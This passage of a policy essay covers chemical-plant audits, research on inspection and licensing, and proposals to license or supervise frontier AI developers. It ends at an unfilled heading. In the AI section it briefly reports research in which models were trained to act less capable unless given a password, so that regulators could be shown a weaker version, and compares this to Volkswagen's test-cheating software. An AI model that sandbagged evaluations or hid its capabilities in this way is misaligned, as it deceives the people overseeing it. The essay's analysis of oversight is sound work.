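European rules might not have covered the depot either. Its 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate was far below the Seveso threshold of 1,250 tonnes for standard fertiliser grade, though much lower thresholds apply to material that fails a detonation test. Thresholds let inspectors concentrate on the largest stocks, but a smaller stock can endanger more people if it is next to a nursing home.

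Gaps in the lists also distort accident statistics. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, counts over 2,800 accidents and 113 deaths at plants in EPA's programme since 2004. EPA's data leave out the 15 deaths at West because no listed chemical caused them. The American and European systems also count different events, so their figures can't show which has the safer plants. On those figures, American plants seem to have many more accidents than European ones but only about half as many deaths a year.

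### Who checks the company's checks?

A company that audits itself may overlook its own bad habits or prefer not to write them down. In 2024 EPA therefore required an outside audit after a reportable accident at any Program 2 or 3 plant. The rule also let EPA order one if conditions at a plant might lead to an accident. The auditor must meet standards for competence and independence, though the company still chooses and pays them. Companies have until May 2027 to comply.

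EPA adopted a similar requirement in 2017 and cancelled it in 2019. Its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) notes that most of the 2017 rule never took effect. In February 2026 the agency proposed either to cancel the 2024 requirement or to limit it to plants with two accidents in five years and end it after ten years. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), expected a final rule by the end of the year. In late September the change was still a proposal.

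EPA argues that it has no data showing that outside audits improve compliance more than self-audits, that there may be too few qualified auditors, and that a poor audit could distract a company from real dangers. It accepts that some companies audit themselves badly and says outside audits have brought clear benefits when it required them in legal settlements. The lack of data is a fair point, but it is partly because the first requirement was cancelled before anyone could study it, and the narrower option would at least produce some data.

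The agency also says that it cannot predict which plants will have a second accident, but by its own figures, 279 of the 801 plants (35%) that had an accident between 2004 and 2013 had another within ten years. Only about 7% of all covered plants had an accident in that first decade, so a plant with one accident was roughly five times as likely as an average plant to have one in the following ten years. This may be because large, complicated plants have more accidents, but it still gives auditors a good idea of where to look. Cancelling the audits would save companies up to $7.5 million a year, about 3% of the total savings EPA expects from its proposals.

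Even a competent outside examiner may lack the power to shut down unsafe equipment, as was the case at a paper mill in Longview, Washington. In July 2025 a contractor found that the wall of a large tank was thinner than the safe minimum and reported that the tank was "not fit for continued service" unless repaired. The contractor found the same problem in October and again in February 2026. The company neither repaired the tank nor took it out of use, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). On 26 May the tank burst and released about 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid, killing 11 people. Investigators have not yet determined the cause. Unlike the contractor, a COMAH inspector who knew of such a report could have prohibited the tank's use.

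### Few inspectors and a shrinking investigator

American inspectors are too few to visit most workplaces. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* reports figures from the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions. OSHA has 618 federal inspectors and the states have 1,033, for about 12 million workplaces, or about 7,300 per inspector. At the current rate, federal inspectors would need 191 years to visit every workplace once, compared with 84 years in 1991. These averages cover shops and offices as well as chemical works. OSHA targets dangerous industries, so inspectors are likely to visit a refinery much sooner, but the United States has no equivalent of Europe's yearly visit to upper-tier sites.

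After a serious accident, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board looks for causes that may not break any rule, such as tired workers or postponed maintenance. Congress created it in 1990, and it started work in 1998. It has fewer than 50 staff and a budget of about $14 million, according to Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. It cannot fine anyone or order repairs. Companies tend to follow its advice anyway, according to TribLive. But the owner of a plant in Columbus, Ohio, where an explosion killed a worker in 2021, had carried out none of the board's five recommendations by October 2026, as Salley (2026) reported in *Safety board*.

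The Chemical Safety Board should have five members but has had two since July 2025. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB’s Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) warns that the board cannot act if the two disagree, and that a single remaining member could not approve investigation reports or safety recommendations. Both members' terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness* (2026).

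The White House proposed closing the board in its 2027 budget, its sixth such attempt. It argues that the board duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA. But those agencies mostly look for violations of existing rules and would have reported little about a chemical that no rule covered. Congress rejected the earlier attempts, but a House bill would cut the board's funding to $8 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Summary*.

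### Why most chemical operators need no licence

Employers usually certify operators partly because chemical processes differ so much. A person who can safely run a chlorine plant may know nothing about making polyethylene, and two polyethylene plants may use different reactors and procedures. A general examination would have to leave out much of what matters in an emergency at a particular plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission avoids this problem by examining each operator for a specific plant, which is practical for a few dozen sites. If three examiners spent one week a year at each of EPA's 12,000 plants, and each examiner could travel for 40 weeks a year, the government would need 900 examiners, about one and a half times OSHA's federal inspectorate.

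Many of those plants are also small. A cold store with two refrigeration technicians could hardly support an 18-month course and a full-scale simulator. Regulators could still examine operators at the most dangerous plants, such as large refineries, but neither Britain nor the US federal government does.

The other reason is that COMAH and the American rules, like those for British reactors, make the company responsible for deciding who is competent to run the plant. Inspectors can ask operators what they would do if an alarm sounded, but usually have no national standard to compare the answers with. At Texas City, an official pass mark might have made it harder to cut back the training department, but licensing operators would not have fixed the faulty gauge.

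### Licensed boiler and power engineers

Boiler operators are the main exception, and in North America their licences descend from the nineteenth-century laws. The United States has no federal licence for operators of factory boilers, but states such as Massachusetts, New Jersey, Ohio and Minnesota license the people who run larger ones, as do cities including New York and Los Angeles. Candidates generally have to complete a period of supervised work and pass an official examination.

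Canada has a more uniform system. Provinces certify "power engineers", or "operating engineers" in Ontario, in classes based on the size of plant a person may run. In Alberta, for example, a second-class engineer can take charge of a plant of up to 10,000 kilowatts and a first-class engineer one of any size. Most provinces share a set of examinations with a pass mark of 65%. A fourth-class candidate sits two papers and a first-class candidate eight, and each class also requires months or years of practical work. Engineers keep their certificates when they change employer, unlike American reactor operators with their licences.

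Examiners can set the same exams everywhere because water and steam behave alike in every boiler, and common codes have made the equipment similar. Chemical plants and refineries often have large boilers too, so many Canadian process operators hold a power engineer's certificate. The certificate is good evidence that they understand pressure, pumps and safety valves, but the employer still has to teach them the plant's own chemistry.

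American waterworks are another exception. Every state certifies the people who run public drinking-water plants. Many of these plants use chlorine, yet the people who make chlorine by the tonne usually need no state certificate. States certify waterworks operators mainly to protect the people who drink the water, and treatment methods are similar enough from town to town for a common examination.

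## 1989 to today: studies of whether inspection and licensing reduce harm

Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has been hurt there or a worker has complained. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have worse safety records than others, even if inspections help. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes, which can make inspections look more useful than they are. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), from AISP, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, warns that comparing inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones "can produce highly inaccurate results". The best remedy is to choose at random which workplaces to inspect.

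### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some firms in high-injury industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not inspected. Each firm had a single site and at least ten employees. The researchers compared how injuries changed in the two groups from 1996 to 2006.

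After an inspection, workers' compensation claims fell by 9.5% and their total cost fell by 26%, so the average claim cost about 18% less. This may mean that inspections prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones. But the 26% figure is less reliable, because a few very expensive claims can change the total a lot. The inspections had no detectable effect on sales, jobs, pay or the firms' survival.

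The design was less random than the title suggests. The US Department of Labor noted in its review that the researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its names, so they had to pick comparison firms from all those that had not been inspected. Some of those firms may have been on the list but were not visited, since inspectors had some discretion. The department therefore rated the evidence as "moderate", though it was reassured that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

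Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) addressed this weakness by studying a federal OSHA programme that randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. This time they knew which other workplaces it could have chosen. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of about 9%. The two inspectorates had very similar effects, which is good evidence that ordinary inspections prevent ordinary injuries. Levine's (2012) statement to Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year extrapolates a long way from 409 Californian firms.

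### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily have to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Plants usually paid about 24,000 rupees ($480), but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year trial with the regulator at 473 plants, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly moved about half the plants to a new system, in which they assigned each plant an auditor at random and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per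 audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles from their boilers, but the engineers found that 59% did. In nearly three-quarters of the audits, auditors reported a figure just under the limit, which would satisfy the regulator without looking suspiciously low.

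Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported higher pollution at the plants that could not choose or pay them, so better auditors cannot explain the whole difference.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. A fall of that size would be about 61 milligrams per litre on one common measure, the oxygen that bacteria use to break down the waste. The average was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a plant could cut its pollution a lot and still break the law. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose.

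A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of this result. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the trial cannot show whether random assignment would work without the repeat measurements or the better pay. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but something else may have changed at the same time.

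The regulator's willingness to punish plants probably mattered too, because an honest report would give a plant less reason to clean up if the regulator never acted on it. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

The result is directly relevant to the American dispute over outside audits of chemical plants. EPA's 2024 rule sets standards for auditors' independence but lets the company choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat did before the trial.

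### More visits or better-chosen ones

The same researchers tested whether more frequent official inspections would help. The Gujarat regulator doubled the inspection rate at a random group of plants, and the researchers required it to choose the extra visits by lot. Compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues argue in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When officials chose which plants to visit, they inspected half of them less than once a year but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers modeled these choices and estimated that inspections targeted by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio comes from simulations, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra visits had little effect. Officials would have done better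 still with good measurements, because they knew little about how much each plant polluted.

These results need not conflict with those from California, where the agency drew its random sample from industries that were already dangerous. Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that OSHA, too, could have prevented about twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better. Both findings support the NRC's practice of choosing what to inspect by its importance for safety. But a regulator that inspects only where it expects problems will not learn how much it misses elsewhere, so it makes sense to keep some visits random.

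### Fines in the newspaper

An inspection may also affect other workplaces. In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines whenever a workplace's penalties exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA issued a press release only about the first. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this difference to measure how publicity affected other employers.

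Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Injuries also fell. Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* reports 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres after a press release. The draft equated one press release with at least 40 inspections, so the figure of 210 clearly depends on the method of calculation. Publicity almost certainly had a large effect, but OSHA has to inspect a workplace before it can issue a press release.

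In the draft, compliance improved only in areas where unions were strong. Johnson concludes that employers feared how their workers would respond to the news, for example by demanding safer conditions or higher pay. The effect might therefore be much weaker where workers have little bargaining power or do not mind the risk.

### Four studies of reactors

When an NRC inspector records no violations, the plant may have complied with the rules or the inspector may have missed something. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein 1989) used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to try to distinguish these cases. Its statistical models allowed for differences in how many violations inspectors detected and for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next. Feinstein then examined how undetected violations were related to "abnormal occurrences", the NRC's term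 for events that matter for public safety.

Nobody can observe undetected violations, so such a model must estimate them from assumptions about how violations and mistakes are distributed. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, criticise Feinstein's assumptions as "rather arbitrary" because no economic theory supports them, but still count the study as evidence that monitoring improves compliance.

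Bizet and colleagues studied France, where every nuclear site has a local commission of councillors, environmentalists, union members and experts. The commissions question plant managers and inform the public, but cannot punish anyone. Their yearly budgets ranged from €5,000 to over €190,000, and the better-funded commissions could hire their own experts.

A local authority that was worried about a plant might give the commission more money, which would make well-funded commissions look ineffective. The researchers therefore used budget changes that resulted from errors in the authority's revenue forecasts, which should be unrelated to the reactor. They also looked separately at automatic shutdowns, which managers cannot hide.

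Bizet and colleagues found that, from 2008 to 2015, giving a local monitoring commission an extra €2,000 a year made plant managers about 1% more compliant with incident-reporting rules, but did not significantly improve safety. Their later paper, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, uses records going back to 1978 and again finds that local monitoring has "little or no direct effect on safety". A regulator that judged plants by their number of reported incidents could therefore mistake better reporting for worse safety. Bizet and colleagues also describe a trial by Telle (2013) in which penalties led firms to report more of their own violations, but more frequent audits did not.

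Owners' finances may matter as much as outside scrutiny. From the late 1990s, utilities whose prices the government controlled sold about half of America's reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at the rest and found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it to save money. In a summary of the research, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman argues that managers in a competitive market benefit from avoiding incidents.

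Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated Hausman's analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods. The improvement was much smaller, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply, but a result whose significance depends on two years is fragile, so it seems safer to conclude that the sales did not visibly harm safety than that they improved it.

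Even that conclusion applies only to faults that soon cost the owner money. A shutdown stops sales at once, so an owner wants to prevent it with or without an inspector. Slow corrosion, as at Davis-Besse, may cost the owner nothing for years while repairs are expensive, so the owner can have a financial reason to delay them.

### Tired, inexperienced and overfamiliar inspectors

Inspectors' experience could also affect safety. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2024), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that American reactors farther from the NRC's regional office had more safety incidents and staff who were less well trained for emergencies. The NRC tended to send less experienced resident inspectors to these plants.

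In the 2025 version of their paper, they estimate that doubling an inspector's experience raises the staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points, and that this avoids about $1.2 billion a year in lost revenue across the industry. That is nearly $13 million for each of the 94 reactors, or about 13 days of a large reactor's output. It is hard to believe that such a small gain in scores could save so much. Remote plants may also differ in other ways, such as how easily they can recruit good staff. The study gives the NRC a reason to review how it assigns inspectors, but it is weak evidence on how much harm better assignments would prevent.

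There is stronger evidence that inspectors' circumstances affect what they write down. Ibanez and Toffel's *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* covers thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited fewer violations when they had spent more of the day inspecting, and when a visit risked making them finish late. They cited more if the previous place they inspected had complied poorly, perhaps because it made them more alert. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if their employers eliminated the effects of the daily schedule and doubled the effect of a bad previous visit. The first change sounds feasible, but it is less clear how anyone would achieve the second.

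Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 private audits of working conditions at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had been to the factory before, if their team had less training or experience, or if the factory was paying for the audit. Returning auditors might find fewer violations because the factory had fixed its problems, so the finding about repeat visits does not prove that familiarity makes auditors lenient. It still lends some support to the NRC's limit on how long a resident inspector can stay at one site.

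### Does licensing people improve their work?

Most research on licensing individuals concerns occupations such as teaching, hairdressing and home repair. About a fifth of American workers hold a licence. States often differ on which jobs need one, so economists can compare the same job in different states. Kleiner and Soltas (2023) estimated that licensing an occupation raises its wages by about 15% and reduces the number of people working in it by about 29%.

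Much better work would justify higher wages, but the evidence that licensing improves work is mixed. Angrist and Guryan (2008) found that when American states required teachers to pass a test, teachers' pay rose but their quality did not clearly improve. Farronato and colleagues (2024) found that in an online marketplace for home improvements, stricter licensing was associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with more satisfied customers.

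Customer ratings are a poor way to judge dangerous work, because a customer may be satisfied with wiring that will start a fire in ten years. Carroll and Gaston (1981) looked at accidents instead and found more accidental electrocutions in states with stricter licensing of electricians. They suspected that a shortage of electricians led people to do their own wiring. But they only compared states with each other, and a state with many accidents might have tightened its rules in response.

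Midwifery provides better evidence. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. Anderson and colleagues (2020) used these differences to estimate that licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 7%. Many midwives at the time had little or no formal training, so licensing could exclude or improve some very poor practitioners. Licensing operators would probably reduce harm less at a company that already trains its staff well.

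Researchers can also count deaths when they study driving licences. Many American states now license teenagers in stages, with supervised practice first and then limits on night driving and passengers. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) found that the stronger programmes were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds. Some teenagers may have waited until 18 to start driving, when fewer of the restrictions applied. A licence can therefore delay harm as well as prevent it, which a study of only 16-year-olds would have missed.

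None of these studies isolates the effect of licensing the people who run a reactor or chemical plant. This would be difficult to do from accident records, because every American power reactor has licensed operators and candidates who fail the examination do not run reactors, so there is no unlicensed group for comparison. The fall in steamboat explosions after 1852 does not isolate the effect of licensing either, because boiler tests began at the same time as engineers' licences.

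Researchers could run a fairer test in a simulator. They could give the same unfamiliar faults to crews that had passed a state examination and to crews certified only by their employer, and record how many diagnosed each fault in time. The crews would have to come from similar plants and have similar experience. The NRC's new rules for advanced reactors may eventually create suitable groups, because some plants will have individually licensed operators and others will not.

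### From fewer injuries to fewer disasters

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones. That works when small and large accidents share a cause, as when a guard on a saw prevents both cuts and amputations. But teaching refinery workers to hold the handrail doesn't stop a tower from overfilling, as one did at Texas City.

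The 9% reductions found in California and in the federal programme are mostly in everyday injuries, so they cannot show how much inspections reduce the risk of explosions. The effect might be larger, because companies have other reasons to prevent common injuries, such as insurance premiums that rise with each claim. Or it might be much smaller, because a missing guard is far easier to spot than a flaw in a hazard analysis.

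Reactor disasters are so rare that it is nearly impossible to test directly whether inspections prevent them. Suppose the chance of core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, a new type of inspection halves it, and researchers randomly assign that inspection to half of the reactors. They would need about 68 cases of core damage to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. America's 94 reactors would take more than 9,000 years to produce that many.

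Researchers therefore use more frequent events, such as unplanned shutdowns, as a substitute for serious accidents. Such events are useful if they share causes with those accidents, but they gave no warning of the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

Chemical plants offer a better chance of an answer. Earthjustice has counted nearly 130 accidents a year at plants in EPA's programme. If EPA randomly chose half of the plants for a new type of inspection that halved their accidents, about a year of data would probably reveal the effect. If the inspections prevented only 10% of accidents, a trial would need data on about 2,800 accidents, which would take more than 20 years to collect. Most of these accidents are far smaller than Bhopal or Texas City, but fires and toxic releases are much more like a disaster than minor injuries such as sprained backs are.

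The NRC could have used its cuts to reactor inspection as a partial test of the old programme, by reducing hours at a randomly chosen half of the plants and comparing shutdowns and equipment failures with those at the other half. Instead it approved the cuts for every plant. By the end of the planned review in December 2028, US reactors will have run for about 260 reactor-years since the decision. If the risk of core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of damaged cores is about 0.026. If the cuts doubled that risk, it would be about 0.052.

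## 2023 to 2025: the first proposals to license AI developers

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told a US Senate committee that AI needed a licensing regime. The idea got far more attention on 16 May, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked another committee for an agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) notes that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal.

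In June Lucy Powell, the digital spokesperson for Britain's Labour Party, then in opposition, told the Guardian that companies should need a licence to build large AI models. She compared such models with medicines and nuclear power, although in Britain a medicine's licence covers a product and a nuclear site licence covers a facility. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but did not mention licences.

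*Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023, gave fuller reasons for government action. It argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that a released model is hard to keep safe, and that copies can spread quickly. The paper proposed safety standards, registration so that officials could see what companies were building, and powers to enforce the standards. One possible power was to require a licence to release a model, or even to develop one.

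In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for a law. Companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants.

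None of these proposals would have required staff to hold individual licenses like those the United States requires for reactor operators. They also left open which models to cover and what a developer would have to prove.

### Approving each model

*Certified Safe* (2024) details how a government could approve models one at a time. It adapts the process that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify a new type of aircraft. A hypothetical "Federal AI Administration" would cover any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up training.

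Before training, the developer would describe the model, its data and its safety measures, and predict the model's capabilities at several points during the run. Officials would check these predictions and the data centre's defences against theft before authorising the run. The developer would then test intermediate versions of the model. If one already matched the world's best model a third of the way through training, officials could order a pause.

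During the same months, the two sides would write a "certification basis", a list of all the requirements the model must meet before release, and plan experiments to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and argue that the model passed. Officials would have full access to the model. They would repeat a sample of the experiments and perhaps add secret ones. An approval would state where and how the developer could use the model, and any other use would be illegal. Inspectors would keep checking after release and could suspend the approval. Each stage would thus end in a hold point, like those that British regulators set for reactors.

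The hardest part is writing the certification basis, the list of requirements a model must meet. The FAA's rules require, for example, that an aircraft's emergency lights work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Such rules draw on decades of experience with accidents, and nobody has a comparable list for AI. *Certified Safe* grades 12 obstacles to its plan and calls five "deep", meaning that the plan needs much more work to succeed. Two of the five are writing the list and showing that a model meets it.

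Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, says that AI testing is in its infancy and that even leading developers discover problems after release. Smith concludes that licences should require rigorous tests, which would take significant research and investment to develop. A weak test is still worth running, but official approval based on one could persuade customers that a model is safer than the test can show.

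A developer could also cheat. Volkswagen put software in 11 million diesel cars that reduced their emissions only during laboratory tests. Researchers have similarly trained AI models to act less capable unless the user enters a password, so a company could show officials a less capable version and use a more capable one itself. *Certified Safe* considers secret internal use another deep problem. It suggests protecting whistleblowers, since it was a Volkswagen employee who first told regulators about the software.

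It describes secret training as a smaller concern, partly because training requires large, visible data centres that a 2023 executive order made companies report to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a regulator would now need a new law to get the same information.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also go out of date quickly. *Certified Safe* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months and computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. After four years, a developer could therefore match an older model with 1/64 of the computation, far below the threshold. Each operation would cost a quarter as much, so the total cost would fall by a factor of 256, from $150 million to about $600,000. The agency would want to lower the threshold to catch dangerous models, but also to raise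 it to avoid having more small developers to oversee than it could handle.

### Three licences instead of one

Approval at release comes too late to stop someone stealing a model during training. Smith therefore considers separate licences for hardware, training and deployment. Microsoft, for example, would need a licence for a data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it.

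In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the campaign group ControlAI also proposes three licences, but its third covers products that other companies build with a licensed model.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train | A plan for managing risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10¹⁷ operations per second | Tracking hardware and checking who the customers are |
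| Application | Developers of products that use a licensed model | Declaring the product's purpose and sector |

The compute licence would apply much more widely than the training licence. Its limit of 10¹⁷ operations per second is about the speed of 100 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost roughly $30,000 each. A data centre running at that speed would take 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to reach the training threshold. The low limit makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a training run between sites, but it would also cover many universities and small firms. The limit for reporting under the 2023 executive order was 1,000 times higher.

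ControlAI would also ban some things outright, including AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that develops or improves other AI. The second ban would stop work that developers already do, such as OpenAI's use of Codex in training new versions of Codex.

The regulator would be a strengthened US AI Safety Institute, independent of the Commerce Department, with a board that could order dangerous models shut down. In June 2025 the Trump administration instead renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to work with companies through voluntary agreements.

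### Pirate radio and powerful incumbents

Tom Wheeler, who wrote the Brookings article, chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In his experience, those licences came to protect their holders more than the public. He expects the same of AI licences, because a licence keeps competitors out.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because two radio stations cannot use the same frequency in the same town, so a licence for one excludes the other. An AI regulator could license every company that met the standard, as governments do with drivers. The cost of meeting the standard could still keep small companies out. *Certified Safe* calls this a "shallow" problem, because the government could subsidise newcomers and only rich companies can afford to train a frontier model anyway. This answer is fair for a rule that starts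 at 10²⁶ operations, but less so for one that starts at 100 chips.

Some critics suspected that Altman wanted a licence for this reason. But in May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". This is hard to interpret, because OpenAI faced much stronger competition by then, including from China.

Wheeler's other objection concerns models whose weights anyone can download. People can run and modify these without asking a licensed company, much as pirate broadcasters ignore radio licences. The commission once shut down a station consisting of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. A modified model on a private computer would be harder to find because it emits no radio signal.

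In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model close to OpenAI's best public models in mathematics and programming. An American licensing requirement would not have stopped DeepSeek from training it, and no regulator could have recalled the copies. Such a requirement could still stop American developers from publishing dangerous weights. If open models stay some months behind the best ones, licensing the leading developers would at least give everyone else those months to prepare.

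Wheeler would keep the agency and standards Altman proposed but apply them to everyone. The commission already applies standards this way to electronic products. A talking Elmo doll, for example, had to meet its limits on radio signals, however the manufacturer designed it. Such standards are easier to apply to radio signals, which an engineer can measure, than to the safety of a model.

### Regulating the company

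By 2025 the computation thresholds also faced the objection that a model below them could outperform larger ones at some tasks. California's legislature had passed a bill, SB 1047, covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it computes for longer after receiving a question. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

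They also show that training computation has become hard to define. Developers use one model to generate training data for another, restart failed runs and may let future models keep learning after release. A law would have to specify which of this computation counts toward its limit, and companies could arrange their training to stay under it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. They suggest, for example, covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current year. Spending is easier for officials to track than training methods, and a high threshold would exempt start-ups.

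Their stronger argument is that many dangers do not come from a single model. A company might fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or let a spy steal a valuable algorithm. It might run hundreds of small models that together can do more than one large model. Product-by-product approval suits medicines because a company rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They think a frontier developer is more like a bank, whose mistakes can make a safe product risky overnight.

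This approach also avoids having to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The company would report at regular intervals on new dangerous abilities in any of its systems, including internal ones, and report sooner if it planned a particularly risky step.

A company could try to stay under the spending threshold by splitting its spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that the split would be obvious. They have no good answer if models well behind the frontier can help make biological weapons, though they suggest that governments would then have to protect critical infrastructure, partly with frontier AI. A spending threshold would also miss a company that found a much cheaper way to build a powerful model.

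Their proposal is about whom to regulate and doesn't specify what the company must do. The duties could range from publishing test results to oversight as strict as a nuclear plant's, with licences and resident inspectors. California's next law, in September 2025, combined the two approaches. Its main duties fall on companies that have both trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $500 million in a year.

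### Supervision, as in banking

A licence mostly lets officials act at fixed moments, such as before a release. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Peter Wills argues for supervision, in which officials can demand almost any information from a company and largely decide for themselves what to examine and how to respond. Wills would let them delay, change, forbid or reverse a model's deployment.

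In bank supervision, for example, the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest banking groups in 2014. Supervisors spend most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that large banks send them. They also meet everyone from directors to trading specialists, and may ask how a manager became comfortable with a particular decision. They mainly judge whether the bank manages its own risks well, but they examine the underlying data when an answer looks wrong or the subject is important enough.

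An AI supervisor could similarly begin with a developer's own safety process. If a test result looked surprisingly good, the supervisor could try to reproduce it. To do so, it might need records of a model's reasoning, logs of what internal agents did, and versions of the model without safeguards. Supervisors would rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

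AI inspectors would not necessarily need to be based at a developer's offices. One American bank regulator keeps staff permanently at large banks, but British regulators generally do not. A nuclear inspector has to see the pipes in person, whereas most of an AI developer's evidence is on computers and could be examined remotely. Inspectors would still need to work on a model's weights on site, because giving the regulator its own copy would create another place from which the weights could be stolen.

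The record of bank supervision is mixed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors concentrated on individual banks and neglected how trouble at one could spread to others. They later added stress tests and began comparing many banks on the same subject. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day, it had 31 open supervisory findings. The supervisors failed mainly at enforcement. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them fast enough.

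### Would supervision suit AI?

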